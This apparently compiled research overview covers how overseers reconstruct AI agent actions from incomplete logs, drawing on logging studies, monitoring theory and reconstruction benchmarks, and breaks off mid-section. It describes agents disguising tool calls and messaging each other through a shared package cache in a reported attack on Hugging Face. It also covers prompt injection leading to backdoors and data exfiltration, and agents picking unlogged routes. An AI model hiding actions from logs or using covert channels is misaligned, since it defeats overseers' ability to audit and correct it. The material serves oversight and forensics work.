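# Reconstructing what an AI agent did from incomplete action logs

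## What does an agent's log record, and what goes missing?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, with little step-by-step direction from a person. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, reads that text, carries out any request in it to run a command, query a service or change a file, and returns the result to the model. A request and its result together make up a tool call. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes this process as a loop in which the model's output triggers tool calls, and the results and error messages feed into the next step, until a stop condition ends it.

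People often do not watch an agent as it runs, so an overseer (the agent's developer, its operator, an auditor or an outside investigator) usually has to work out afterwards what happened. The overseer relies mostly on action logs, which are any stored records of the agent's actions, whoever keeps them. The most detailed is usually the transcript, the ordered record of one run with its messages, tool calls, results and sometimes the model's reasoning. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), logs can include prompts, model responses, terminal commands, replies from outside services, timestamps and error codes. Many systems keep only some of these.

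### One action, several records

Suppose an agent runs a script that tidies a customer spreadsheet and uploads it to a server. The transcript records the command and whatever the script printed. If the call went through a gateway, a relay between the agent and its tools, the gateway may log it too. The operating system can record the new process and the files it opened, and network equipment can record a connection to some address. Comparing the spreadsheet with yesterday's copy would also show what changed. An end-state record is a snapshot of files, accounts or databases taken after a run and kept separately from the action log.

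These records overlap only partly. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that picks up a malicious instruction from a web page and plants a backdoor. A monitor inside the application records only a successful "execute script" call, and a monitor in the operating system records only a process writing to a file. Neither record links the request to its effect, so neither reveals the backdoor.

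Their tool, AgentSight, collects both streams and joins them using three clues: which process started which, whether an event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether the same filename, address or command appears in both streams. In one test, hidden text on a web page led an agent to send a file listing the machine's user accounts to a collection server. AgentSight merged 521 raw events from that run into 37. Zheng and colleagues write that the three clues together establish causation definitively. That seems too strong, because although process ancestry is strong evidence, many unrelated events can occur within half a second on a busy machine.

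### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) is the best source for a concrete picture of what an investigator finds. Gruber and Hilgert examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps such as Telegram. It can run commands, control a browser, send email and start scheduled jobs. They installed it on a virtual Linux machine, copied the disk before and after a single action, and compared the copies to link each changed file to that action. They also read the source code to learn where to look.

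Most of the evidence sits in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The runtime logs are elsewhere, in a temporary directory.

| Record | What it holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls with results, any reasoning the model provider returned | Editable files on the user's own disk |
| Runtime logs | Start and end of tool calls, connection events | OpenClaw deletes files older than 24 hours |
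| Scheduled-job history | Times and outcomes of jobs | The actions may sit in a separate transcript |
| Register of subagents (helper agents) | Which helper started, when and for what task | Entries can disappear on completion, or an hour after creation |
| Configuration backups | Earlier models, settings and permissions | Only approximate dating |
| Memory and instruction files | Notes and rules that shape the agent's behavior | Contents change over time |

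The transcript stores each tool call as two entries. One has the tool's name, its arguments and a unique identifier; the other repeats the identifier and adds the output, an error flag and a timestamp. The runtime logs use the same identifiers, so an investigator can check the transcript against them. A call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone tampered with the transcript. However, the logs are kept for only 24 hours, so this check is of little use to an investigator who arrives a week later.

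OpenClaw does not store the context it assembles for the model at each step, which is the complete text on which the model's next output depends. Investigators have to approximate it from memory files and settings that may have changed since. If the agent edited those files with its own tools, the transcript allows a partial reconstruction of earlier versions, but a user's edit in a text editor leaves no tool call. Such an edit is an off-log state change, meaning a change to a file, account or system that no log entry records, though its result may still be visible. The record of the model's reasoning is also incomplete, because OpenClaw can store only what the model's provider returns, which for current Claude and Gemini models is summaries and encrypted data.

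An investigator also can't fill gaps in the log by running the agent again. Gruber and Hilgert kept everything they could control the same and still got different traces. A request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to a file of recurring tasks.

Their study covers one program on one operating system. It leaves out working memory and network traffic, and does not test how long the traces survive. Some of the gaps result from OpenClaw's design choices. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research system, TRACE, that does save the complete context before every model call. TRACE also logs each request to the provider, each tool call and all file changes in the agent's workspace.

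### What agent logs usually contain

Like OpenClaw's, agent logs commonly contain detailed records of local tool calls but little context. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026, some about producing logs and the rest about organizing or analyzing them. The logging systems in these studies commonly record the inputs and results of individual model and tool calls, runtime data such as timing and token use, and enough context to tie events to a run. They less often record the agent's reasoning, the permissions that governed an action, or the links between one agent's actions and another's.

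Software can copy an input or output at the moment of the call, but a permission gets into the log only if a developer arranged to attach it to the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history that may show that a message was sent, but not which user request authorized the recipient or which company policy allowed the message.

Wang and colleagues also found that most systems log from inside the agent's own framework, which captures rich context but misses what happens outside the framework. A smaller group logs from outside, at the gateway or the operating system, and few systems do both. They judge that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence the system omitted during the run. The survey covers research papers and mostly excludes industrial documentation, so it is a weak guide to what commercial products record.

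### Why entries go missing

An unlogged action is one that appears in none of the logs available to the overseer. The cause matters because some causes leave a visible gap in the record and others leave it looking complete.

Actions are often missing from a log because nobody built anything to record them. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) describes an agent with a batch tool that could run a script of many operations in one call. The two call logs recorded each batch as a single entry, with the script's text but no line for each operation. The agent sent 85.6% of its 1,283 actions through the tool, though Theodoro had predicted 5% to 30%.

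Logging systems also lose entries they should have kept. In a later experiment, Theodoro repeatedly shut down and restarted the relays that carried two logs to storage. On average, one log missed 19% of the actions and the other 30%, and 6.8% appeared in neither log nor in the end-state record. Because the outages were deliberate, these figures don't show how much is ordinarily lost, but smaller failures do happen by accident. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) mentions rare faults in its own logging system that lost some actions and were unrelated to the sabotage under study.

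Other records get cut off, as OpenClaw's runtime logs do after a day, or rolled back. If an agent creates an account, uses it and deletes it, the final state of the database may look as if nothing had happened. Theodoro deliberately gave agents tasks in which later steps corrected or reversed earlier ones, and about two fifths of the actions left no trace in the end state.

An altered entry is worse than a missing one because it gives false information. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, agents had made some tool calls appear to run one command while they ran another. Tamper-evident logs would not catch this, because they expose later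 edits and these entries were misleading when first written.

Sometimes somebody else has the missing entries. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployments where several vendors each hold part of the trace, and agent outputs copied into a ticketing system that strips out the details of how they were produced. In these cases the overseer lacks access to the records, which better recording software on the overseer's own machine would not fix.

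Finally, an agent can act or communicate through a side channel, a route that isn't recorded. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR found that they left messages by creating directories in the cache of a shared software-package repository. This required only the permissions needed to install packages. A log of ordinary messages between agents would not have included these messages.

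### Coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues separate two ways in which a record can fall short. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. Record fidelity is the share of the needed details that survive for each recorded action, averaged over the recorded actions. If $C$ is the set of recorded relevant actions, $F(s)$ the set of fields needed to reconstruct action $s$, and $R(s)$ the set of fields the record preserves, then

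$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{\text{number of relevant actions}}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{s \in C} \frac{|F(s) \cap R(s)|}{|F(s)|}.$$

Suppose an agent makes 10 calls to a database, and the log records 9 of them. For 3 of those, the log includes the arguments, meaning the actual query. For the other 6, it records only that the agent called the database. Coverage is 90%, but an overseer who wants to know what the agent asked for can reconstruct only 3 of the 10 calls.

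Fidelity depends on which fields the overseer needs. If the overseer needs the tool name and the query, the three full entries score 1 and the six bare ones score 1/2, for an average of 6/9, or about 67%. If the overseer also needs the returned data, and the log didn't keep it, fidelity falls to 4/9, or about 44%, and no call can be fully reconstructed. The tenth call affects neither figure because fidelity averages over recorded actions only, so a log that omits most actions can still score well if it records the rest in full.

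Coverage is also hard to calculate in practice, because the formula's denominator is the true number of actions and the log supplies only the 9. The 10 has to come from ground truth, an independent and complete record against which an inference can be scored. Experimenters can build such a record, but investigators of a real incident usually don't have one.

### Four things an overseer may want to know

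A transcript with full arguments is best at showing which actions occurred. Even then, a missing field can make it impossible to tell whether an action broke a rule.

Reconstructing the order of events requires more information. Nian and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that queries customer records and drafts an email, which a policy check blocks. The agent revises the text and tries again, and the email is sent after a person approves the second attempt. A log with only the query and the final email would look the same if nothing had been blocked. Merging several logs adds another difficulty because their clocks can disagree. Theodoro ran every component on one laptop, and two of the clocks still differed by more than half a second in 4 of 420 runs.

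Even a complete log can mislead investigators about attribution, that is, about which agent, person or organization carried out a recorded action. When OpenClaw's main agent starts a subagent, the subagent's transcript can label the main agent's instructions as coming from the "user". Gruber and Hilgert note that investigators need the session records to trace such entries back to the main agent. Without those records, investigators may blame the machine's owner for instructions the owner never typed.

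The number of missing actions is the hardest thing to determine from the log itself, because an unrecorded action usually leaves no visible gap. Numbered entries help only if the counter increased with every action, logged or not. An investigator may also learn that about twenty actions are missing without being able to tell what they were.

A finding is unsupported if it goes beyond the available evidence, even if it is true. In the database example, "the agent made nine calls" is unsupported and false, because a tenth call is missing from the log. "The agent never queried the payroll table" may well be true, but it is also unsupported, because the missing call or any of the six unrecorded queries could have involved that table.

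## What can be inferred in principle from a partial record?

A log with missing entries is the agent's true history with some actions erased. Several histories could usually have left the same log, and an overseer who has only the log can't tell which of these compatible histories happened. A claim about the run is established if it holds in all of them, refuted if it holds in none, and undecidable from that log if it holds in only some.

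Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, uses the same logic to define monitors, which are programs that watch a running system and report whether it has a given property. Let $H$ be the set of histories the system can produce, $\text{obs}(h)$ the record that history $h$ leaves, and $u$ the log in hand. The compatible histories are then

$$C(u) = \{h \in H : \text{obs}(h) = u\}.$$

The monitor outputs "true" if the property holds throughout $C(u)$, "false" if it fails throughout, and a question mark otherwise.

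### A run with one hidden step

Suppose an agent has four tools, which read, write, upload and delete files. Its log numbers every action, and one entry is missing:

1. Read customers.csv
2. (missing)
3. Read prices.csv
4. Write summary.txt

The missing step could have used any of the four tools. "The agent read the customer file before the price file" is established, because it is true in every history compatible with the log. "The agent did nothing between those two reads" is refuted, because the numbering shows that there was a step between them. "The agent uploaded a file" is undecidable. The overseer may think an upload unlikely, but the log doesn't rule it out.

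Now suppose that entry 3 instead records the successful deletion of draft.txt, and that a snapshot from before the run contains no such file. Only step 2 could have created the file in between, so step 2 must have been a write, not an upload, even though its entry is still missing.

This conclusion assumes that no other program writes to the folder and that each step does only one thing. With a batch tool like the one in Theodoro's experiment, a single step could both create the draft and upload the customer file, so whether the upload happened would again be undecidable.

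So an inference depends on $H$, the overseer's model of what could have happened, as much as on the log. Without a model, Bollig notes, a monitor has to treat every sequence of events as possible, and a missing step could be anything. A model that is too narrow is more dangerous, because the overseer can "establish" something false. For example, if the agent has a fifth tool that the overseer doesn't know about, the true history may not be in $H$.

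The numbered log at least shows where the missing step was. Bollig calls observation synchronous when every step produces at least a blank, as in this log, and asynchronous when unseen steps are not recorded at all. Many agent logs are closer to the asynchronous case.

### One missing field can defeat a whole class of rules

Nian and colleagues apply the three verdicts to rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval from the user". The verdict for a given record is that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the question is undecidable. They prove that a rule is undecidable if checking it requires a field that no relevant entry contains, however many events the log holds.

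Suppose a company has 20 rules for its agent, and 8 of them depend on whether a user approved something. If the log format has no place for approvals, the company can check at most 12 of the 20 from its logs, even if it records ten times as many tool calls.

Nian and colleagues say that the result isn't deep. It follows almost directly from their definition, under which a rule is decidable only when the record preserves every field the rule needs. The test by compatible histories can settle a few more cases. If the approval service was offline all day, every compatible history contains an unapproved call, so the overseer can establish a violation without an approval field. Nian and colleagues allow for such cases when they discuss later recovery, since they call a field unrecoverable only if it also left no trace in the surviving content.

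### Hidden events that show up later

A hidden action may have visible consequences, and the theory of discrete-event systems gives conditions under which those consequences reveal the action. The theory describes a machine or program as moving between states through distinct events. Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1995) introduced its central concept in *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems*. A system is diagnosable if an observer can always infer that a hidden fault has occurred within a bounded number of steps after the fault. The theory assumes that faults are unobservable because, as *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) points out, diagnosing an observable fault is trivial.

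Diagnosing a fault within $D$ steps is impossible exactly when the system has two histories, one with a fault and one without, that produce identical observations until $D$ steps after the fault.

Bollig illustrates the possibilities with four small systems, adapted in the table to describe an agent that may make one hidden upload. In all four, a run without an upload produces routine entries forever.

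| What the log shows when there is an upload | Can the overseer detect it? |
|---|---|
| Routine entries for the upload and the next step, then warnings forever | Yes, two steps later |
| Routine entries forever | No |
| A blank entry for the upload, then routine entries forever | Yes, if the log keeps the blank |
| Routine entries for any length of time, then warnings forever | Eventually, but with no limit on the wait |

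In the blank-entry system, the upload can be detected only under synchronous observation, where the log keeps its blanks. If the logging software drops them, the log becomes identical to the one in which routine entries continue forever, and the upload can't be detected.

If there is no limit on how long warnings can be delayed, an overseer who has seen a thousand routine entries still can't conclude that no upload took place, because the warnings may be yet to come. But in the system where warnings follow two steps after an upload, an overseer who has seen only routine entries knows that no upload happened two or more steps ago. More generally, Bollig proves that for a single observer, being able to detect every fault within $D$ steps is equivalent to being able to certify, after a delay of $D$ steps, that none had occurred.

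The equivalence fails when several observers hold separate records and don't combine them. Suppose every upload leaves a trace in one of two vendors' logs, but which one varies. After an upload, one vendor will know about it. But if there was no upload, neither vendor can confirm that from its own log, because the trace might be in the other's. They could confirm it by pooling the logs. This is a reason to collect logs that contain nothing suspicious as well as those that do.

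Opacity is the opposite property. A secret event is opaque if the observer can never establish that it occurred, because anything the observer sees is also compatible with a history in which it didn't. The system that produces routine entries forever is opaque with respect to uploads. Opacity is a stronger condition than a failure of diagnosability. If uploads through one tool trigger warnings and uploads through another don't, the system is neither diagnosable nor opaque, because the overseer can detect only some uploads.

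Designers may want opacity for good reasons, such as keeping outsiders from learning that someone opened a confidential file, but an agent trying to hide its actions would want it too. Under the basic definition, the observer may still be able to tell that the secret event did *not* happen. Hiding both its occurrence and its absence requires a stricter definition.

A computer can check in polynomial time whether a finite model of the system is diagnosable within a fixed delay. Checking opacity is PSPACE-complete, and the known methods can take time exponential in the size of the model. For AI agents, getting a model is a bigger obstacle, because an agent that can run arbitrary commands has too many possible histories to write down. The theory is easier to apply to a narrow question about part of the system, such as whether every upload through a company's gateway must produce an entry in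 the billing records within a minute.

### Filling gaps from the agent's goal

A hidden step must be something the agent was able to do, and investigators usually narrow the possibilities further by assuming the agent was working on its task. If an agent whose task was to send a newsletter exported a customer list and later opened the mail tool, it probably drafted the newsletter in between.

Plan recognition makes this type of inference precise. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) starts from a model of the available actions, a list of possible goals and a sequence of observed actions. The observed actions must appear in the full plan in the same order, but they need not be consecutive, so a plan $a, b, c, d, e, a$ fits the observations $b, d, a$ but not $b, d, c$. A goal explains the observations if at least one optimal plan for reaching it fits them.

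In one of their examples, an agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it move from A to B and, later, from F to G. Some shortest routes to I and to K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does. The observer can therefore rule out C and has learned something about the unseen moves, although I and K both remain possible.

The test uses a planning program to compute the lowest cost of reaching each goal, first with any plan and then with only plans that include the observed actions in order. If the two costs are equal, the goal remains possible. The method can also use the absence of an action from the record as evidence. If an action is always logged when it happens and the log doesn't contain it, the overseer can remove it from the actions available to the planner.

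The assumption that agents follow the cheapest possible plan is very strong. A single detour can rule out every goal, including the true one. In a second paper a year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced it with a softer assumption that cheaper plans are more likely. Let $c(G,O)$ be the lowest cost of reaching goal $G$ with a plan that fits the observations $O$, and $c(G,\bar{O})$ the lowest cost with a plan that doesn't. Then

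$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\bar{O} \mid G)} = e^{-\beta\,[c(G,O) - c(G,\bar{O})]},$$

where the positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans. With $\beta = 1$, if fitting the observations costs two extra steps, an agent with that goal would be about seven times less likely to produce them than not. Bayes' rule combines these figures with a prior probability for each goal. The model takes a shortcut by considering only the best plan on each side. If four plans are equally cheap and one fits, it treats fitting and not fitting as equally likely, although three of the four plans don't fit.

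Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six sets of problems, revealing between 10% and 100% of the actions in a hidden plan. One set concerned computer intrusions and had 15 possible goals. With an exact planner and 10% of the actions visible, the true goal was always among those ranked most likely, and on average 1.8 goals tied for first place. With 50% visible, the true goal was always the only one ranked first.

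The method achieved these good results with very little evidence, but under favorable conditions. The hidden plans in the intrusion problems were optimal, the list of goals always included the true one, and the experimenters sampled which actions to reveal. In kitchen problems with suboptimal plans and only three possible goals, the method missed the true goal in about one problem in eight when a tenth of the actions were visible.

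Both assumptions are needed. If the agent doesn't pursue its goals at least roughly efficiently, the visible actions reveal little about the hidden ones, because any sequence of hidden steps is as plausible as any other. The probabilities always add up to 100% over the listed goals, so if the true goal is missing from the list, the method will assign a high probability to a wrong one. Plan recognition is therefore weakest in some of the cases that overseers most want to investigate, such as when an agent has followed a malicious instruction on a web page and may be pursuing a goal its overseer never thought to include.

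### What a silent log is worth

Even when a claim is undecidable, the record can make it more or less probable. Suppose that 1% of runs include a forbidden upload, and that the recorder catches 90% of uploads and never reports one falsely. Of 100,000 runs, 1,000 include an upload, and 100 of those have logs that show no upload. The logs of the other 99,000 runs show none either. In total, 99,100 runs have logs that show no upload, and 100 of those runs include one. Seeing such a log therefore lowers the probability of an upload from 1% to about 0.1%.

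If uploads instead escape the recorder 90% of the time, 900 of the guilty runs are silent, and the probability is 900 in 99,900, or about 0.9%. The silent log has barely changed anything. In general, if $p$ is the prior probability of an upload and $m$ is the probability that an upload escapes the record,

$$P(\text{upload} \mid \text{silent log}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)}.$$

The formula needs the escape rate for uploads, which can be very different from the rate for actions in general. If a log records 900 of an agent's 1,000 actions, its action coverage is 90%. But if 10 of the 1,000 actions were uploads and the log contains only one of them, uploads escape 90% of the time. An overseer who used the overall loss rate of 10% in the formula would get 0.1% instead of the correct 0.9%.

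This error would not arise if the log lost entries at random, meaning that an entry's chance of surviving didn't depend on what the agent had done. The surviving entries would be a fair sample, and the overall loss rate would apply to uploads, apart from chance variation. Loss is nearly random when a server drops one message in ten regardless of content. It depends on behavior if, for example, the recorder covers the company's gateway and uploads tend to bypass it. Collecting more entries from the same recorder doesn't correct the bias. An overseer could measure the share of uploads the log misses by making test uploads and counting how many are recorded, but this covers only the routes the overseer thinks to test. If the agent deliberately picks unrecorded routes, the tests will overstate how complete the log is.

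When the chance of losing log entries depends on what the agent did, a visible gap is also evidence about what it did. Suppose again that 1% of runs include an upload. Gaps appear in 1% of runs without an upload but in half of runs with one, perhaps because the agent restarts the logging program. Finding a gap then raises the probability of an upload from 1% to about 34%. If gaps were equally common in both types of run, the probability would stay at 1%.

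Access rules also cause loss that isn't random. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) contains 72 artificial tasks in which a system has to answer a question from documents, some of which it may not be allowed to see. In one task, the visible documents about a company takeover support going ahead with caution, but a restricted memo reveals an uninsured liability that makes blocking the deal the right answer. Random loss would sometimes remove that memo and sometimes a harmless note, whereas the access rule removes the memo every time, leaving a coherent but misleading file.

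Tallam compared simple programs that handle such gaps in different ways. One answered from the visible documents without mentioning that any were missing, and gave a falsely complete answer in all 58 tasks where important evidence was hidden. Another reported what was missing and which conclusions this affected, and never gave a falsely complete answer. These outcomes follow from how Tallam wrote the programs, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how often real systems have it. The tasks are also easier than most investigations in one respect. In the takeover example, a visible document states that restricted material exists, but usually nothing in a log shows that an action went unrecorded.

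### Answers broad enough to be safe

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, requires a reconstruction to include everything the agent did, though it may also include things the agent didn't do. Such a reconstruction is called a sound over-approximation. An investigator with half of the records may be unable to say exactly what happened, but can be certain that the agent did nothing outside the reconstruction. The reconstruction should narrow as more records arrive.

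To achieve this, the overseer has to keep every compatible history, including the improbable ones. The record also has to show whether an entry is missing or nothing happened at that point. In the four-step run, an overseer who mistook the gap at entry 2 for inactivity would be left with only one history, which would be false.

Tallam suggests giving each record identifiers that point to related records, so that an investigator can tell when one is missing. These identifiers don't reveal every gap. Nian and colleagues found that their measure of how much of a run's structure a log covers can't distinguish a stage that never happened from one that wasn't recorded. They suggest that agents may need to log an explicit marker when they enter and leave each stage, but treat the question as open.

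Entries missing from the end of a log are especially easy to overlook, because no later entry reveals the gap. Tallam tested this by deleting one random entry from each log in a set where every entry is cryptographically linked to the one before. Checking the links detected 88.2% of the deletions, and all the missed ones were at the end of a log. Regularly saving a separate, verifiable record of the latest entry raised the detection rate to 100%.

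Tallam also tested a reconstruction program on 1,000 artificial workflows and reports that it never left out a real action. This property, called soundness, is easy to achieve on its own. The answer "the agent may have done anything its permissions allowed" is sound for every agent that stayed within its permissions, and it requires no log. A reconstruction's practical value depends on how tight its bounds are, which Tallam proposes measuring but gives no results for. Tallam also reports that the reconstructions never shrank as more records became available, although the paper's definition requires them to narrow. The test therefore doesn't show that extra evidence made the answers more precise.

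The bounds can be very wide. If three steps are missing and each could have been any of 20 actions, 8,000 histories are compatible with the record. If an agent could read 10,000 files and one of its commands is missing from the log, the sound answer may be that it could have read any of them. That answer helps the overseer contain an incident by replacing every password in those files, but it does little to identify which customers' data leaked. The overseer can narrow the answer by assuming that the agent was working on its assigned task and needed only three of the files, but if that assumption is wrong, the narrower answer may exclude what the agent did.

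## How accurately are agent actions reconstructed in controlled tests?

In a controlled test, experimenters have the full record of an agent's run but show only part of it to a reader, usually another AI model. They then score the reader's answers against the full record. Such tests can measure both whether an answer is true and whether the visible evidence supports it, and the two scores can differ widely.

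### True answers without evidence

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) scored both in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank where agents carry out a user's requests and some of the documents they read contain planted instructions. Before each tool call, the agents had to list the labels of the inputs they were relying on, such as "in-3". The researchers used a fixed rule to pick one action from each run and one value in that action, such as an account number. This gave 64 usable cases out of 96.

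For each case, the readers had to say whether the value appeared in the user's request, which earlier records, such as files the agent had opened, contained it, and which of those records the agent cited. The last question is the hardest because a label such as "in-3" identifies a record only if the investigator has the table that links labels to records. Yun and colleagues supplied this table in some conditions and withheld it in others.

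In rcase-001, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it, citing only "in-3". In the tool log, the number appears in the bill before the transfer, which answers the second question with or without the table. The first question has no supported answer in either condition, because the readers never saw the user's request. The third depends on the table, which has a row linking "in-3" to the bill. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two readers, correctly named the bill both times, but without the table it was guessing, because the visible evidence didn't rule out that "in-3" was the user's request.

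Each answer is scored separately for truth and grounding. It is true if it agrees with the full record, and grounded if it states exactly what the visible evidence justifies, which may be that nobody can tell what happened.

| Answer to the third question in rcase-001 | Agrees with full record? | Grounded? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No table, "the bill" | Yes | No | Unsupported assertion |
| No table, "can't tell" | No | Yes | Justified abstention |
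| Table, "the bill" | Yes | Yes | Supported finding |
| Table, "can't tell" | No | No | Unwarranted abstention |

The third question required the table in 28 of the 64 cases. In the other 36, the agent had left no list of citations, or the visible evidence already showed that no cited record contained the value. The results for the 28 cases were:

| Reader | Table | Justified abstentions | Supported findings | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported but true |
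|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet made unsupported assertions in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of them matched the full record. Scoring only whether its answers were true would have given Sonnet 79% on questions it had no evidence to answer.

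Supplying the table mostly gave the readers evidence for answers they had already guessed correctly. Over all 64 cases, Sonnet's grounded answers rose from 26 to 49, but its agreement with the full record rose only from 46 to 49. Luna's grounded answers rose from 38 to 49, and its agreement rose from 43 to 49. In 11 cases, asking a second reader would not have exposed the guessing, because both readers gave the same true but unsupported answer when the table was missing.

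Yun and colleagues also wrote a simple program that searches earlier records for the value and looks up the labels in the table, if there is one. It gave the grounded answer in all 64 cases in every condition. Without the table, it abstained in exactly the 28 cases that needed the table. A perfect score is expected because the program applies the same rules that define a grounded answer, but it does show that these questions can be answered without a language model. Even with the complete table, the two models each gave 15 ungrounded answers.

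The cases come from only 13 tasks in one simulated bank. Both models ran with reasoning switched off and might do better with stronger settings. The experimenters removed the table deliberately, so the study doesn't show how often real records lack one.

### Seeing a failure without seeing its cause

A reader can fail to reconstruct an agent's actions because the log lacks the necessary information or because the reader interprets it poorly. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that both can produce the same score. Zhu and Pu (2026) separated these causes in *TelemetrySuffBench* by showing five models the same runs with different fields removed.

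In each artificial run, a chain of components has to update one record, such as a support ticket. In 216 of the 312 runs, one component selects a reference to the wrong record. Nothing looks wrong until a later component uses that reference, updates the wrong record, and fails a final check. The reader has to say whether the run failed and which step introduced the mistake.

With the full log, all five models detected nearly every failure, and they named the exact step in 34% to 97% of the failed runs. Zhu and Pu cut the log down to event types, statuses, tool names and arguments, and the links between events. Detection stayed near 100%, but the models found the right step at most 0.5% of the time. In about 98% of their answers, they named the step that updated the wrong record, where the damage became visible. Results were similar with the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry, a widely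 used standard for software logs.

Removing only the references that the components had selected also brought the score for the exact step to zero. This is partly because Zhu and Pu built the failures in pairs that differed only in where the wrong reference entered. Without the selected references, the two runs in a pair look identical, so no reader could be right more than half the time on average. The models scored zero because they nearly always picked the step where a component used the wrong reference.

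For such a pair, the evidence is insufficient to name a step, and the models were instructed to say so. When the record was otherwise detailed, Claude Opus 5 still named a step in 12.5% of these cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. When most of the other fields were hidden too, no model named a step. The models seem to have judged the evidence partly by its quantity, though neither version of the record had enough information to answer the question.

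Prompting the models to rule out the alternatives before answering cut the rate of unsupported answers to 38.9% for GPT-5.5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Opus 5. It made no difference for the other two models. With the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol also declined 34% of the questions it could have answered, up from 24%.

The high scores with full records may not carry over to real failures. On 218 public traces of agents that failed without any injected fault, the same models identified the decisive step only 10% to 24% of the time.

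Simple automatic checks can also overrate a record. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) tested a rule that accepts audit evidence as sufficient whenever a trace exists. The rule accepted 56 of 64 cases, but 48 of those 56 lacked something the audit needed.

### Noticing that a record has changed

In the tests above, the visible parts of the record are accurate. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) also altered some records. They ran five scaffolds on 14 coding tasks and gave the resulting records to three AI models and a panel of human volunteers.

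With the records, the three models identified the fault that the agent was supposed to fix in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the finished code. But the models overrated their evidence. The share of quoted passages that they labeled as resting on something other than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points too high.

The experimenters then deleted, rewrote or invented one item in each of 115 records. They kept only sets of alterations that a strong model couldn't reliably identify when shown the original and altered copies side by side, so the results apply to careful tampering.

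| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three humans | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records. In a separate test, the scaffold left one of the model's replies out of its record. Sonnet flagged 7 of the 14 incomplete records as unfaithful and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Neither could reliably tell when something was missing.

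A mechanical comparison with a second log did much better. Dai and colleagues separately logged the traffic between scaffold and model and the processes and file changes on the machine, then compared that log item by item with the scaffold's record. On 84 runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records.

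It also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold for coding agents, rejects some of the model's replies, such as those with several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs in that set, and the records still looked complete.

### Which actions belong to the same job?

Investigators also have to sort actions by job. A company may have hundreds of agents working at once, with their actions mixed together in the logs of shared tools. If one job leaked a document, the investigator needs to know what else that job did.

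Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, call the unit of interest a delegation, meaning the lasting permission that a user or service gives an agent to carry out some work. It also covers the work of any subagents that the agent starts. Ordinary logs rarely record which delegation an action belongs to, so investigators usually group actions in one of these ways:

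- **By trace.** In this sense, a trace is a set of events that share an identifier, which software passes from each call to the calls it triggers. An agent that starts several searches in parallel, or retries one later, can create a new identifier each time and so split one job into many traces. A single trace can also contain work done under several delegations.
- **By session.** Subagents often run in sessions of their own, and retries can open new ones. A flat session number doesn't show which session started which.
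- **By time window.** If two jobs overlap, a window wide enough to capture all of one will include parts of the other.

Mishra and Sharad give an example in which one agent, within a short period, reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. Each of the five events has its own trace identifier. Grouping by time gives one job, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by trace gives five. The log contains no evidence for choosing among these groupings. Mishra and Sharad prove that if no field carries information about delegation, different assignments of actions to delegations produce exactly the same log, so the right grouping cannot be determined from it.

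One study simulated 3,000 runs of each of three workflows to measure how badly the usual methods do. In the first workflow, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and then combines the results. In the second, the agent passes work to other agents. The third involves many failed attempts and retries. Depending on the tool, 60% to 80% of events had a trace identifier.

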